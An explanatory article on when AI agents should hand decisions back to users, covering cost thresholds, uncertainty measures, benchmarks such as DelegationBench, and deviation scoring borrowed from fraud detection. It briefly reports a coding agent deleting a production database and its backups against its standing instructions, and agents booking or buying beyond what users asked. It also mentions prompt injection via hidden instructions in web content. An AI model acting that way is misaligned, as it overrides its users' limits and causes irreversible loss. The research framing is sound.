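# Deviation from a user's past behaviour as a trigger for AI agents to defer

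## When an agent should hand a decision back to its user

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that operates other software to carry out tasks such as sending an email, booking a table, paying a bill or deleting a file. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*, a term from the law of agency; here the principal is usually an individual user. *Deference* means handing a decision back to the user instead of acting, whether by asking a question, waiting, or requiring proof of identity. An agent that defers too seldom makes mistakes with the user's money and data, but deferring too often leaves the user doing most of the work.

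Agents of this kind are now available to ordinary consumers. In November, Google announced that it was making Tasks, a mode of its Gemini assistant, free in six countries (Woodward, *Put Gemini to work for you*, 2026). By early December it had extended Tasks to 184 more markets, though not yet to Europe (Simons, *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, 2026). The assistant phones businesses, books appointments and checks out through Google Pay, and it draws on the user's emails, calendar, passwords and payment cards (Newsroom America, *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*, 2026). An agent with this much access can make severe mistakes. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, without asking for confirmation, although its standing instructions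 prohibited destructive operations.

A *trigger* is the condition that makes an agent stop and defer. Some triggers are actions on a fixed list. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the company's browser agent aims to ask for confirmation before steps such as sending messages and submitting forms, and may leave others, such as finalising a payment, to the user. Other triggers depend on the case. One is *self-uncertainty*, the agent's measured doubt about its own interpretation, answer or next action. Another is deviation from a *baseline profile*, a stored summary of what the user has done or approved. The agent compares each new action with this profile, and the size of the difference is the *deviation score*. Security tools already use a similar method. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026)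 describes AgentGuardian, a system that learns normal behaviour during a staging phase and compares later actions with it in the background, without the user's knowledge.

### Missing facts and missing permission

An agent may need to ask because it lacks a fact. For example, a user says "reorder the coffee", but the order history contains two kinds. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stop when they should, calls this a missing critical parameter, meaning that the instruction omits something without which the agent cannot identify one correct action. An agent fails the test if it silently picks a coffee, or if it orders first and mentions the problem afterwards. The reason, according to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), is that an agent that fills a gap in the instruction with a guess or a default makes a decision on the user's behalf.

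An agent can also know every relevant fact and still lack permission. In an example from *HINTBench* (2026), a user asks only for a comparison of hotels, and the agent books one. The user hadn't asked for a booking, even though nothing about the hotel was unclear. *HINTBench* counts it as a different error when the user asks for a booking and the agent skips the final check of price and cancellation terms. In that case, the user has authorised that kind of action, and the agent has only left out a step.

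The two gaps have different remedies, which *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) scores as separate responses. A missing fact may be in the user's records. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can either search old records or ask a person, and each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that the records contain the fact, and each search has an even chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success, the second has 17% if the first fails, and the third has 10% if both fail, so at some point asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

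Permission is harder to look up. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) points out that if an agent asks why the user wants to cancel an order, the answer does not authorise the cancellation. In the system it proposes, each confirmation allows one exact action, once. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly keeps permissions in a ledger that only a verified act of consent or revocation can change. Read literally, these strict standards mean that a user's approval of fifty grocery orders would not authorise another.

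*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) is somewhat more lenient. The instruction "Cancel my reservation" assumes that there is only one. The agent may act on such an assumption if it has seen that the assumption holds, the user has settled the point, or the agent tells the user about it while the action can still be undone. For ambiguous instructions, the paper also quotes an older rule from American agency law, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" ordinarily has no authority to act.

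### The basic cost rule

Both kinds of question take up the user's time, so an agent needs some way to decide which ones are worth asking. The simplest rule compares two costs. Let *p* be the chance that the user would object to the action, *L* the loss if the agent goes ahead and the user does object, and *c* the cost of interrupting. The agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c* / *L*.

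If a wrong grocery order would cost the user €90 and an interruption costs the equivalent of €0.50, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an objection exceeds 0.50 / 90, which is about 0.56%, or one in 180. The threshold is 5.6% for a loss of €9 and 0.02%, or roughly one in 4,800, for a loss of €2,400. The loss, *L*, depends on how much of the harm can be undone as well as on the price. If a shop takes back a wrong delivery, the user loses only some time and perhaps a fee, but a bank transfer to a swindler may be impossible to recover.

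The €0.50 is what the user would give up to avoid the interruption. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) uses the same kind of weight, the amount of task reward a user would trade for one unit less of demand on their attention. Wang and colleagues divide the burden of an interruption into the notification, the time spent answering, and the delay to the task. This division changes the advice, because an agent with other work to do while it waits is held up less, and so can do better by asking early even if it is no more uncertain.

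The rule simplifies an older analysis. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on which option had the highest expected utility. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against that probability, and the lines cross at two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

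The upper threshold corresponds to the cost rule above. The lower one matters for actions the user has not requested. If a suggestion would be worth €10 to a user who wants it, and asking costs €0.50, the agent should ask only if the chance that the user wants it is above 5%. Once a user has given an instruction, doing nothing is seldom sensible, so the agent mostly has to choose between acting and asking.

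People seem to consider both how uncertain they are and how bad a mistake would be when deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) found that a model of expected regret, which combines these two factors, explained people's questions better than models that left out either one. The experiments did not vary the burden of asking, so they don't show whether people weigh it against expected regret.

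Relying on an average can also lead an agent to accept a small chance of a large loss. A 0.01% chance of losing €2,400 has an expected cost of €0.24, so the agent would make the payment under the simple rule. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore adds a second test to the cost comparison, under which the agent proceeds only if the probability of a loss above a set size is also below a limit.

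### When asking helps

The cost rule depends on the assumption that asking the user prevents the loss. For that to happen, the user must see the question, understand it and answer correctly before the harm is done. Wang and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption so they can study timing separately from reliability.

The 0.56% threshold in the €90 example assumes that the user catches every bad payment when asked. If the user approves one bad payment in five without reading the request, asking averts only 80% of the expected loss, and the threshold rises to 0.50 / 72, or about 0.69%. If the user approves everything by reflex, asking averts nothing, and no probability of error would justify the interruption. Another measure, such as blocking the payment, might still avert the loss. The wording of the request affects how many bad payments the user approves. *Designing for Doubt* recommends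 that the agent name the specific action and its key details instead of asking a generic "are you sure?".

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot whose task has failed. The robot can act on its own diagnosis or first ask a human, whose answer may be correct, useless or wrong. When its diagnoses are right 40% of the time, the average loss is 7.0 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The robot should ask when its accuracy is below 59%. Raising the penalty for a question from 3 units to 6 lowers that threshold to 24%, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

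A related correction comes from research on *learning to defer*, which trains a model together with a rule for passing cases to an expert. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, contrast it with an older rule by Chow, under which a classifier abstains whenever its confidence in its best answer falls below a level that the costs determine. With the figures of the grocery example that level would be 99.44%. Chow's rule gives abstaining a fixed price, and takes no account of who handles the case next. In learning to defer, the system hands a case over only if

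expected loss if the agent decides > expected loss if the person decides + cost of asking.

High uncertainty alone does not justify asking the user. Suppose an assistant has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong descaler for a coffee machine, the user has a 25% chance, and a wrong choice costs €4. The expected loss is €1.20 if the assistant chooses and €1.00 if the user does. Asking would save €0.20 but cost €0.50, so the assistant should choose by itself or check the manual. Users have a much larger advantage on questions about their own wishes, so a missing preference is usually a better reason to ask than a missing technical fact.

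Lin and colleagues note that an irreversible step removes options, so handing a decision back to the user helps most before the agent takes such a step. Two situations can carry the same risk of failure even when a quick question to the user would prevent failure in one and come too late in the other.

### A household assistant in four situations

For example, an assistant that orders groceries and pays bills for one user might have a year of orders and payments to compare each new task against. It can also estimate how sure it is that it has understood the task. A task can be typical or unusual for the user whether the assistant is sure or unsure of its reading, which gives four combinations.

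| Agent's own doubt | Fit with the user's past | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | Usual | The weekly grocery order, about €90, from the same shop |
| Unsure | Usual | The regular oat drink is out of stock, and two similar products could replace it |
| Sure | Unusual | A clear instruction to pay €2,400 to a payee the user has never paid |
| Unsure | Unusual | An invoice for €310 from an unknown company, which may be a real bill or an advertisement made to look like one |

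In the cost rule, *p* is the chance that the user would object, and self-uncertainty and deviation are each only partial evidence of it. If the user objects to one weekly order in 500, the expected loss is €0.18 and the assistant should place the order. The assistant may be split fifty-fifty between oat drinks and still have no reason to ask, because the expected cost is only €0.40 if a wrong carton annoys the user to the value of €0.80. If one of the products contains nuts and someone in the house is allergic to them, the loss is much larger and the assistant should ask.

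The €2,400 payment is the opposite case. The instruction names the payee, the amount and the date, so the assistant has nothing to be unsure about. Yet even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user would object gives an expected loss of €2.40, nearly five times the cost of a question. A trigger based only on self-uncertainty would let this payment through and might well stop for the oat drinks, while one based only on deviation would do the reverse. Both would stop at the invoice, where even a 20% chance of a false bill means an expected loss of €62.

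### What an unusual action may signal

A high deviation score shows that the €2,400 payment is unlike the user's earlier ones, but not why.

An unusual instruction may come from a thief who has the user's phone, or from text that the agent has read. Google's help page warns of the latter, called *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a website, email or document as if they came from the user. Asking the user to confirm can fail to prevent any of the loss when the phone is stolen, because the question reaches the thief. Proof of identity is then more useful than confirmation.

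The agent may have misunderstood the user, who may have meant €240 or wanted a reminder to pay. The same help page lists wrong quantities, wrong buttons and purchases without the user's permission among the mistakes its browser agent can make. An agent's confidence is a poor guide, since it may be entirely sure of a misreading. Restating the payee and amount plainly gives the user a chance to catch the error.

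The instruction may also be genuine and the agent may have read it correctly, but the user's past behaviour may give no reason to infer that they approve of the consequences. If an agent has paid €60 electricity bills for a year without complaint from the user, it can infer little about whether the user wants to be consulted before it pays €2,400. The agent lacks permission, which the user can give only by approving this payment or setting a rule that covers it.

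An unusual payment may also be legitimate. For example, a user with a leaking roof may owe a €2,400 deposit to a roofer they have never paid before. People move house, change their diet and change their minds, and every regular payee was new once. An assistant that defers on every first payment to a payee will therefore raise some *false alarms*, deferrals over actions that the user would have approved.

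## Triggers based on the agent's own uncertainty

An agent can estimate its own uncertainty without any record of the user's past. It needs only the instruction, the current state of the website or app, and the language model that chooses the next action. The main measures are the probability of the chosen action, disagreement among repeated runs, a written confidence estimate from the model, and the number of options that remain plausible.

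### Probabilities and repeated samples

A language model writes text in small pieces called *tokens*, and gives every possible next token a probability. If an action consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole action has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, derive three uncertainty scores from such numbers:

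- *Sequence probability* is the negative logarithm of the product, −(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ), which is 1.02 in this example. It tends to grow with the length of the action.
- *Perplexity*, as they compute it, is the same sum divided by the number of tokens, here 0.34.
- *Mean token entropy* also takes account of the tokens that the model did not choose. It is high when several tokens were about equally likely at each position.

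They tested the scores on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean mug on a desk. One model took 2,411 steps in 100 tasks, and another, GPT-5.2, labelled 1,555 of them as sensible and 856 as mistakes. They report the ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen sensible step. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Mean token entropy reached 0.710, sequence probability 0.704 and perplexity 0.684. The same scores did worse (0.596 to 0.682) on the reasoning the model wrote before each action, perhaps because there are many ways to word the same thought.

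The agent can also estimate its confidence by running the model several times on the same input. If seven of ten runs choose the same oat drink, the agent can take 70% as its confidence in that choice. For free text, *semantic entropy* first groups answers that mean the same, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. Lin and colleagues point out that actions are harder to group, because differently worded commands can have the same effect and identical commands can have different effects. For example, a command to pay a bill settles it the first time but overpays it if repeated. Some systems instead compare separately trained models, whose disagreement may also indicate an unfamiliar input.

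Drawing ten samples takes roughly ten times as much compute as drawing one, and may not give a better signal. On the ALFWorld steps, none of the twelve measures that rely on repeated samples scored above 0.671. However, the model had to pick a short command from a fixed list, which probably favours measures based on token probabilities.

Limited access to the model also restricts how its uncertainty can be measured. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that most commercial services don't expose token probabilities and that repeated sampling is too slow for an interactive agent. The remaining option is to ask the model how sure it is.

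### Stated confidence and calibration

An agent can state its confidence in one extra line of output, and this works with any model. Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round numbers, and that training on human preferences may reinforce this pattern.

*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. *Expected calibration error*, the usual measure of the mismatch, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence in 60 actions, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 70% confidence in another 40, of which 28 (70%) are right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, and the weighted average is 9 points, or 0.09.

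A score can be perfectly calibrated and still not help an agent choose which actions to ask about. For example, an agent that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every action the same score. A badly calibrated score can still rank actions from safer to riskier, but the cost rule requires an accurate probability. With the grocery order's threshold of 0.56%, an agent that states only 95% or 100% would always ask when it states 95% and never ask when it states 100%.

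GPT-5.1's stated confidence was far too high in Matsnev's tests, with calibration errors ranging from 0.24 to 0.66 across five sets of tasks and three ways of prompting.

An average can also hide errors in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 questions by searching for articles and, at each step, estimate the chance that its final answer would be right. The overall calibration error was 0.125, but the estimates were 17 points too low on average at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth. Correcting all the estimates with a single formula reduced the overall error to 0.028 but left an error of 0.260 at the worst step they scored. Few runs lasted six steps, and the model dates from 2024, so these figures may not apply to newer agents. If the pattern holds for agents that shop or pay bills, they would be most overconfident near the end of a task, which is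 often when they spend the user's money.

Small chances of failure at each step add up over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time independently, a task of 50 steps succeeds only 61% of the time. Real steps are seldom independent, so multiplying their probabilities can give the wrong figure for the task even if each one is calibrated. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives 25%, but the true figure is 50% if both steps depend on the same coin landing heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

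Multiplying step confidences can also make the resulting score look more informative than it is. In Matsnev's ALFWorld runs, such scores separated successes from failures with a ROC-AUC of 0.90 to 0.96, but replacing the confidences with random numbers still gave 0.92 to 0.94. The scores mostly measured run length, because they fall as a run gets longer and failed runs were longer.

### Conformal prediction sets

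*Conformal prediction* produces a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. KnowNo, a robot-planning system from 2023, popularised its use as a rule for asking for help. Lin and colleagues set out the rule, which works in three steps:

1. The developer chooses a target, for example that the set should contain the right option in at least 90% of tasks.
2. The developer collects tasks with known answers and records the score that the model gives to the right option in each. With 99 tasks, the 90th-highest of these scores becomes the cut-off.
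3. In a new task, the agent keeps every option that scores at or above the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the agent acts, and if several remain, it asks.

Suppose the model scores four possible replacements for the oat drink at 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.25, two remain, so the household assistant asks the user and can limit the question to those two. With a cut-off of 0.35, only the first remains, so the assistant orders it. A stricter target lowers the cut-off, so the sets grow and the agent asks more often.

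The method does not need calibrated scores. If the model often gives the right option a low score, the method sets a lower cut-off and the agent asks the user more questions. But the guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, so a cut-off based on grocery orders carries no guarantee for invoices.

The 90% is also an average over all tasks, including those where the agent asks. If half of all tasks leave a single option and every miss falls among them, then the agent is wrong in one in five of the tasks where it acts without asking. The guarantee weakens further over several steps, since ten steps with a 5% chance of a miss at each can add up to a 50% chance of at least one miss. Piatrashyn and colleagues also object that the model has to score every possible action, which takes a lot of computation when there are many.

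### Ambiguous requests and missing knowledge

Suppose a user tells an agent to renew the insurance. The agent may be unsure which of the user's two policies to renew, or whether the insurer needs a new form. The first is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which here comes from ambiguity in the request, and the second is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Lin and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when the request is ambiguous, and searching or handing over the task when the model lacks knowledge. A single low confidence score doesn't show which of these responses the agent needs.

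Matsnev's method therefore has the agent state two numbers at every step. *Action confidence* is how likely the next action is to advance the task. *Request uncertainty* runs from 0, when the instruction has exactly one correct reading, to 1, when critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification whenever request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, however confident it is in the action.

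The study compared the two-number method with two simpler ones across five models. In one, the agent stated a single confidence at each step, and in the other it could also see its earlier statements. Matsnev made half of the instructions incomplete by removing details such as colour and material in a simulated shop, and by removing either the object or its destination in ALFWorld. The F1 score combines the share of questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete instructions that led to a question. Averaged over the five models, F1 on ALFWorld was 0.68 for the two-number method, against 0.39 and 0.50 for the simpler ones. In the shop it was 0.46, against 0.18 and 0.21.

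These gains look smaller beside an agent that always asks, which would score about 0.67 because half of the instructions were incomplete. The method does beat that agent on ALFWorld when measured by how often it correctly decided whether to ask, which was 68% of the time. In the shop it decided correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance. Models also differed widely, as GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the incomplete shopping requests and GPT-5.1 asked about 11%.

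The extra instructions may also have interfered with the agents' work on the tasks. Average task success fell from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0% with the two-number method, though chance could explain a difference that small.

### Predicting failure and preventing it

A good estimate of an agent's uncertainty is useful only if stopping leads to a better result than continuing. Piatrashyn and colleagues tested a system in which a small, cheap model runs the agent and passes a step to a larger model when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. No person is involved. They set the threshold so that the larger model would handle about five steps per task in a calibration run.

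On 400 ALFWorld tasks, the small model (Qwen3-80B) alone succeeded 68% of the time. With perplexity as the trigger for deferring to the larger model, GPT-5.2, success rose to 80.8%, slightly above the 78.3% that GPT-5.2 achieved alone, although GPT-5.2 handled only about 15% of the steps. On MiniGrid, a puzzle in which the agent must find a key and open a door, the combination reached 95%, against 99% for GPT-5.2 alone.

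Much of the improvement came from the larger model's help rather than the choice of when to call it. Passing steps to GPT-5.2 at random, at a similar rate, gave 77% on ALFWorld and 93% on MiniGrid, so the uncertainty score added about four points on ALFWorld and two on MiniGrid. On ALFWorld it also tended to trigger late, when the small model was already deep in a failing attempt. A late trigger does little harm in a simulation where the agent can keep trying, but a question to the user can't prevent a payment that has already gone out.

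Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, directly measured where help makes a difference. They took 1,864 completed runs by two agents, went back to every step except the last, and inserted one of four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect, a critic's feedback, a next action from a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. They then let the agent continue to the end each time, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

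In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, the agent's uncertainty was fairly good at predicting which runs would fail, with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.73, but poor at predicting where help would work. When the help was advice based on past failures, the best of 14 uncertainty measures had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of intervening at each step. The measures that best detected failing runs were also not the best at identifying the steps where intervening helped.

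Help could also harm successful runs. Intervening at a random step lowered their scores by up to 0.14 on average for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured outcomes and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. It improved results in all 12 settings they tried, by 7.8 points on average. Its main input was uncertainty scores, so they contain useful information, but a simple threshold on one of them uses it poorly.

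As in learning to defer, the case for getting help depends on how much better the outcome is with help than without it, which Lin and colleagues call the *intervention advantage*. These experiments used automated help, so they don't measure this advantage when the agent asks a user. If the agent's action is sound, the user can simply approve it, which should do less harm than unwanted advice.

### DelegationBench: judging and acting

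An agent can leave the decision to the model's own judgment instead of calculating a score. *DelegationBench*, by Pochampally, tests how well that works on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Each of ten models from five families judged every scenario five times.

The core is 48 matched pairs, in which the two scenarios are meant to differ in one feature only. There are 12 pairs for each of four features:

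- *Scope*: the user asked for the action, or for something narrower. The agent moves a meeting after the user says to move it, or after the user only asks for a list of conflicts.
- *Stakes*: a mistake would cost little or a lot.
- *Reversibility*: the agent moves a file to the trash, or deletes it permanently.
- *Visibility*: other people will see the result, or they won't.

The other 60 scenarios are checks, such as paraphrases, cases with a missing fact, and harmless actions described in alarming words.

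Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and the models matched their majority answer between 51% and 73% of the time. Pochampally also wrote a keyword rule that requests information if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing facts, asks permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule matched the students' majority answer 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded in the expected direction in 22 to 34. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, as a deliberate counterexample, so it shows only that high agreement doesn't prove good judgment. The model with the highest agreement, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did not change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs about stakes.

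Scope had by far the largest effect. When the user had not asked for the action, the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the share of students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. Irreversibility lowered the models' rate by 17 to 63 points and higher stakes lowered it by 0 to 65, but visibility made little difference. The figures for stakes and reversibility are less certain because 13 of the 24 pairs about them also changed something else. Rewording the question in five equivalent formats shifted one model's rate of acting by 52.5 points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by only 4.2.

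Pochampally then gave the models simulated tools and had them carry out the task in 48 of the scenarios. The models could still ask the user a question at any point, but every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action.

| Model | Agreement with students | Asked permission when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
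| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

The two models that agreed most with the students had the largest falls. A developer who chose a model by its answers about proposed actions could therefore end up with one that hardly ever asks.

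The cause of the gap is unknown. When acting, the models had to construct their own action instead of being shown one, answered in a different format, and saw no mention of permission. If the judging format makes models more careful, a separate check before each action might lead them to ask some of the questions they left out when acting, but the study did not test this.

When a model did ask, Pochampally replied with a plain approval. The model then went ahead in 97.5% of cases where it had asked a simple permission question, but in only a third of cases where it had asked about timing, which a yes does not answer. Three models scored between 97.3% and 100% on cases that an explicit policy settled. Models have difficulty when nobody has written down what the user allows.

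*DelegationBench* is small and synthetic, and three students cannot represent users in general. The four features it varies also do not include departure from the user's past behaviour, so it gives no evidence on whether models ask more often when an action is unusual for a particular person.

### Certainty about the instruction, ignorance of the user

The household assistant's €2,400 payment would probably pass all four measures. The model would give the payment command a high probability, produce the same command in ten out of ten runs, state high confidence, and have only one option in its conformal set. Better calibration would not change this, because the model's certainty about what the instruction says would already be justified.

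Request uncertainty comes closer to a trigger based on the user's past behaviour, because it concerns the user's preferences. But Matsnev's prompt has the model consider whether "a real user" would be satisfied with any valid option, which is a question about people in general.

People differ in what they are willing to delegate. Pochampally's three students split two to one on 70 of the 149 scenarios that had a majority answer. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times in 81% of the scenarios where the students split and in 78% of those where they were unanimous. A trigger based on disagreement among a model's answers would therefore have been no more likely to stop the agent where the students disagreed than where they agreed.

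Suppose two users give the same model the same instruction to clear out old downloads, and in both cases it is about to permanently delete the same files. The uncertainty scores will be the same, even if one user has always deleted such files and the other has always archived them.

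## Building a profile of the user and scoring a departure from it

An agent needs a record of each user's past actions to tell a user who always deletes old downloads from one who archives them. Most methods of scoring a departure from such a record come from computer security and card-fraud detection, which have used these records for decades.

### From single payments to a profile

In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed a general model for detecting intruders on computer systems. In her model, the system keeps a profile of each user's past activity, compares every new log entry with it, reports large departures, and updates the profile over time. NIDES, which the research institute SRI International developed in the early 1990s, works the same way. Its profiles hold frequencies, averages and similar statistics instead of the full log, according to *The NIDES Statistical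 Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994). One profile took up about 100 kilobytes.

A bank receives a card payment as a row of attributes. These include the time, amount and type of payment, the cardholder's age, country and credit limit, and the merchant's category and country (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020, *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*). None of these shows whether €140 is a lot for a particular customer. In 2008, Whitrow and colleagues therefore added totals and counts of recent payments, such as how much the customer had spent in the past 24 hours in a given country or kind of shop. With these figures, their random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, detected 28% more fraud (Lucas, Portier and colleagues, 2019, *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs*).

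Later researchers tied the counts to the current payment, for example by counting the customer's payments in the past day at the same shop. This shows whether the customer is a regular there, whereas a count for one particular shoe shop would be zero for nearly everyone. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of features that covers eight periods, from one hour to a week, with separate figures by merchant and country. The set also includes a test of whether a payment falls within the customer's usual hours. Lucas and Jurgovsky found no consensus on the best periods, which researchers mostly choose by rule of thumb.

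For example, before the household assistant pays the roofer €2,400, it could work out that the user has made three payments totalling €190 in the past week, none to the roofer, and no payment above €200 in the past year.

What the profile contains also depends on who keeps it. Wickramanayake and colleagues point out that a bank has a record of where a customer shops but not what they buy, and an online shop records only what the customer buys from it. An assistant that handles both orders and payments could record where the user shops and what they buy, but it would miss anything the user does without it.

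### Standard scores and moving averages

The simplest deviation score is the *standard score*, the distance from the average in units of the usual variation:

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *x* is the new value, *m* the average of past values and *s* their standard deviation. If the user's past orders average €80 with a standard deviation of €15, a €140 order scores (140 − 80) / 15 = 4.0.

How rare a score of 4.0 is depends on the shape of the distribution. If order sizes followed a normal curve, about one order in 32,000 would be at least this large. But spending usually has a long tail of large amounts, so *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), which describes Visa's payment model, uses the logarithm of the amount. On a log-normal curve with the same average and standard deviation, the €140 order scores 3.1, and about one order in 1,000 would be at least as large.

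NIDES counts how often a subject's past values were at least as unusual as the current one and converts that frequency into a score, so it doesn't have to assume the values follow any curve. A value in the most unusual 5% gets 1.96, for example, and no score can exceed 4.0. This method needs enough history to estimate how often rare values occur, which a user with 50 grocery orders doesn't have.

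A plain average gives a two-year-old order the same weight as last week's. An *exponentially weighted average* gives more weight to recent ones:

new *m* = *a* × old *m* + (1 − *a*) × *x*

The ageing rate *a* lies between 0 and 1, and older records lose weight faster when it is lower. In *Detecting Unusual Program Behavior Using the Statistical Component*, Anderson, Lunt and colleagues (1995) explain that at a rate of 0.8 a record loses about half its weight after three more records, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The average then draws on the equivalent of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 records.

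The same method can update the standard deviation:

new *s*² = *a* × (old *s*² + (1 − *a*) × (*x* − old *m*)²)

With a rate of 0.9, a €140 order moves the average from €80 to €86 and the standard deviation from €15 to €22.9. A second €140 order the following week then scores only 2.4. It looks much more normal than the first, mainly because the first order increased the standard deviation.

### Distance to the nearest past case

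An average can describe an order that the user has never placed. Suppose someone alternates between €40 top-up orders and €120 main orders. The average is €80, so an €80 order gets a standard score of zero, although it matches neither habit. An agent can avoid this by measuring how far a new case is from the most similar past one:

*d* = the smallest value, over all past cases *i*, of √(((*x*₁ − *x*ᵢ₁) / *s*₁)² + … + ((*x*ₙ − *x*ᵢₙ) / *s*ₙ)²)

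Each term is the difference in one feature, such as the amount or the hour, divided by that feature's usual variation. If each kind of order varies by about €10, the €80 order is 4 units from the nearest past order. Wickramanayake and colleagues cite a fraud detector that measures in a similar way how closely a cardholder's new payment resembles earlier ones.

Measuring the distance to the nearest past case requires storing individual cases rather than a short summary, which increases the privacy risk. The designer must also decide how much a difference in category counts, because a new payee has no natural equivalent in euros. One strange payment in the history is enough to make a similar payment look familiar. Using the distance to the fifth-nearest case would reduce this problem, but the user would then have to pay a new plumber several times before those payments stopped scoring as unusual.

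### Surprise

The next example is a €90 payment to a payee the user has never paid. Its amount scores (90 − 80) / 15 = 0.67, which is unremarkable. The payee is unusual, but this formula can't score it because a payee has no average or standard deviation.

A probability works for both amounts and categories. If a model of the user gives an event the probability *P*, its *surprise* is

−ln *P*(event | the user's history)

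measured in *nats*, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. Suppose 4 of the user's 200 past payments went to payees who appear only once in the record. The Good–Turing method, a standard way to estimate the chance of something not seen before, takes this proportion as the chance that the next payee will be new. The chance is 4 / 200 = 2%, so a new payee has a surprise of −ln 0.02 = 3.9 nats. A familiar one has a surprise of only 0.02.

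For amounts, Yeh and colleagues give the formula

(*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²) + ln *σ* + ½ ln 2π

where *y* is the logarithm of the amount, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation that the model expects on that scale. They use it to train the model, but the same quantity can score a payment. It makes the €140 order 4.8 nats more surprising than an order at the centre of the curve, and the €90 payment 0.3 nats more.

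If the features are independent, their surprises can be added. The total is then about 4.2 nats for the €90 payment to a new payee and about 4.8 for the €140 order from the usual shop, so two very different departures get nearly the same score. But features are seldom independent. First payments to a roofer or a garage, for example, are often large, so adding the surprise of a new payee to the surprise of a large amount counts part of the same departure twice.

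NIDES combines its measures by averaging their squares:

*T*² = (*S*₁² + … + *S*ₙ²) / *n*

On this scale, the square of an ordinary measure averages 1. With only the amount (0.67) and the new payee (a 2% event, which converts to 2.33), the €90 payment would have a *T*² of 2.9. Adding eight measures on which the payment was ordinary would lower *T*² to about 1.4. Averaging is therefore good at detecting an intruder who behaves a little oddly in many ways, but poor at detecting a payment that is unusual in only one.

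Lucas and Jurgovsky describe another measure, *trading entropy*, which tracks how evenly a customer's spending is spread over merchants and scores each payment by how much it changes that spread. Oddly, a larger payment can get a lower score. If the user has paid a grocer €600 and an electricity company €300, a €90 payment to a new payee raises the entropy by 0.25 nats, but a €2,400 payment raises it by only 0.12, because most of the money has then gone to one payee.

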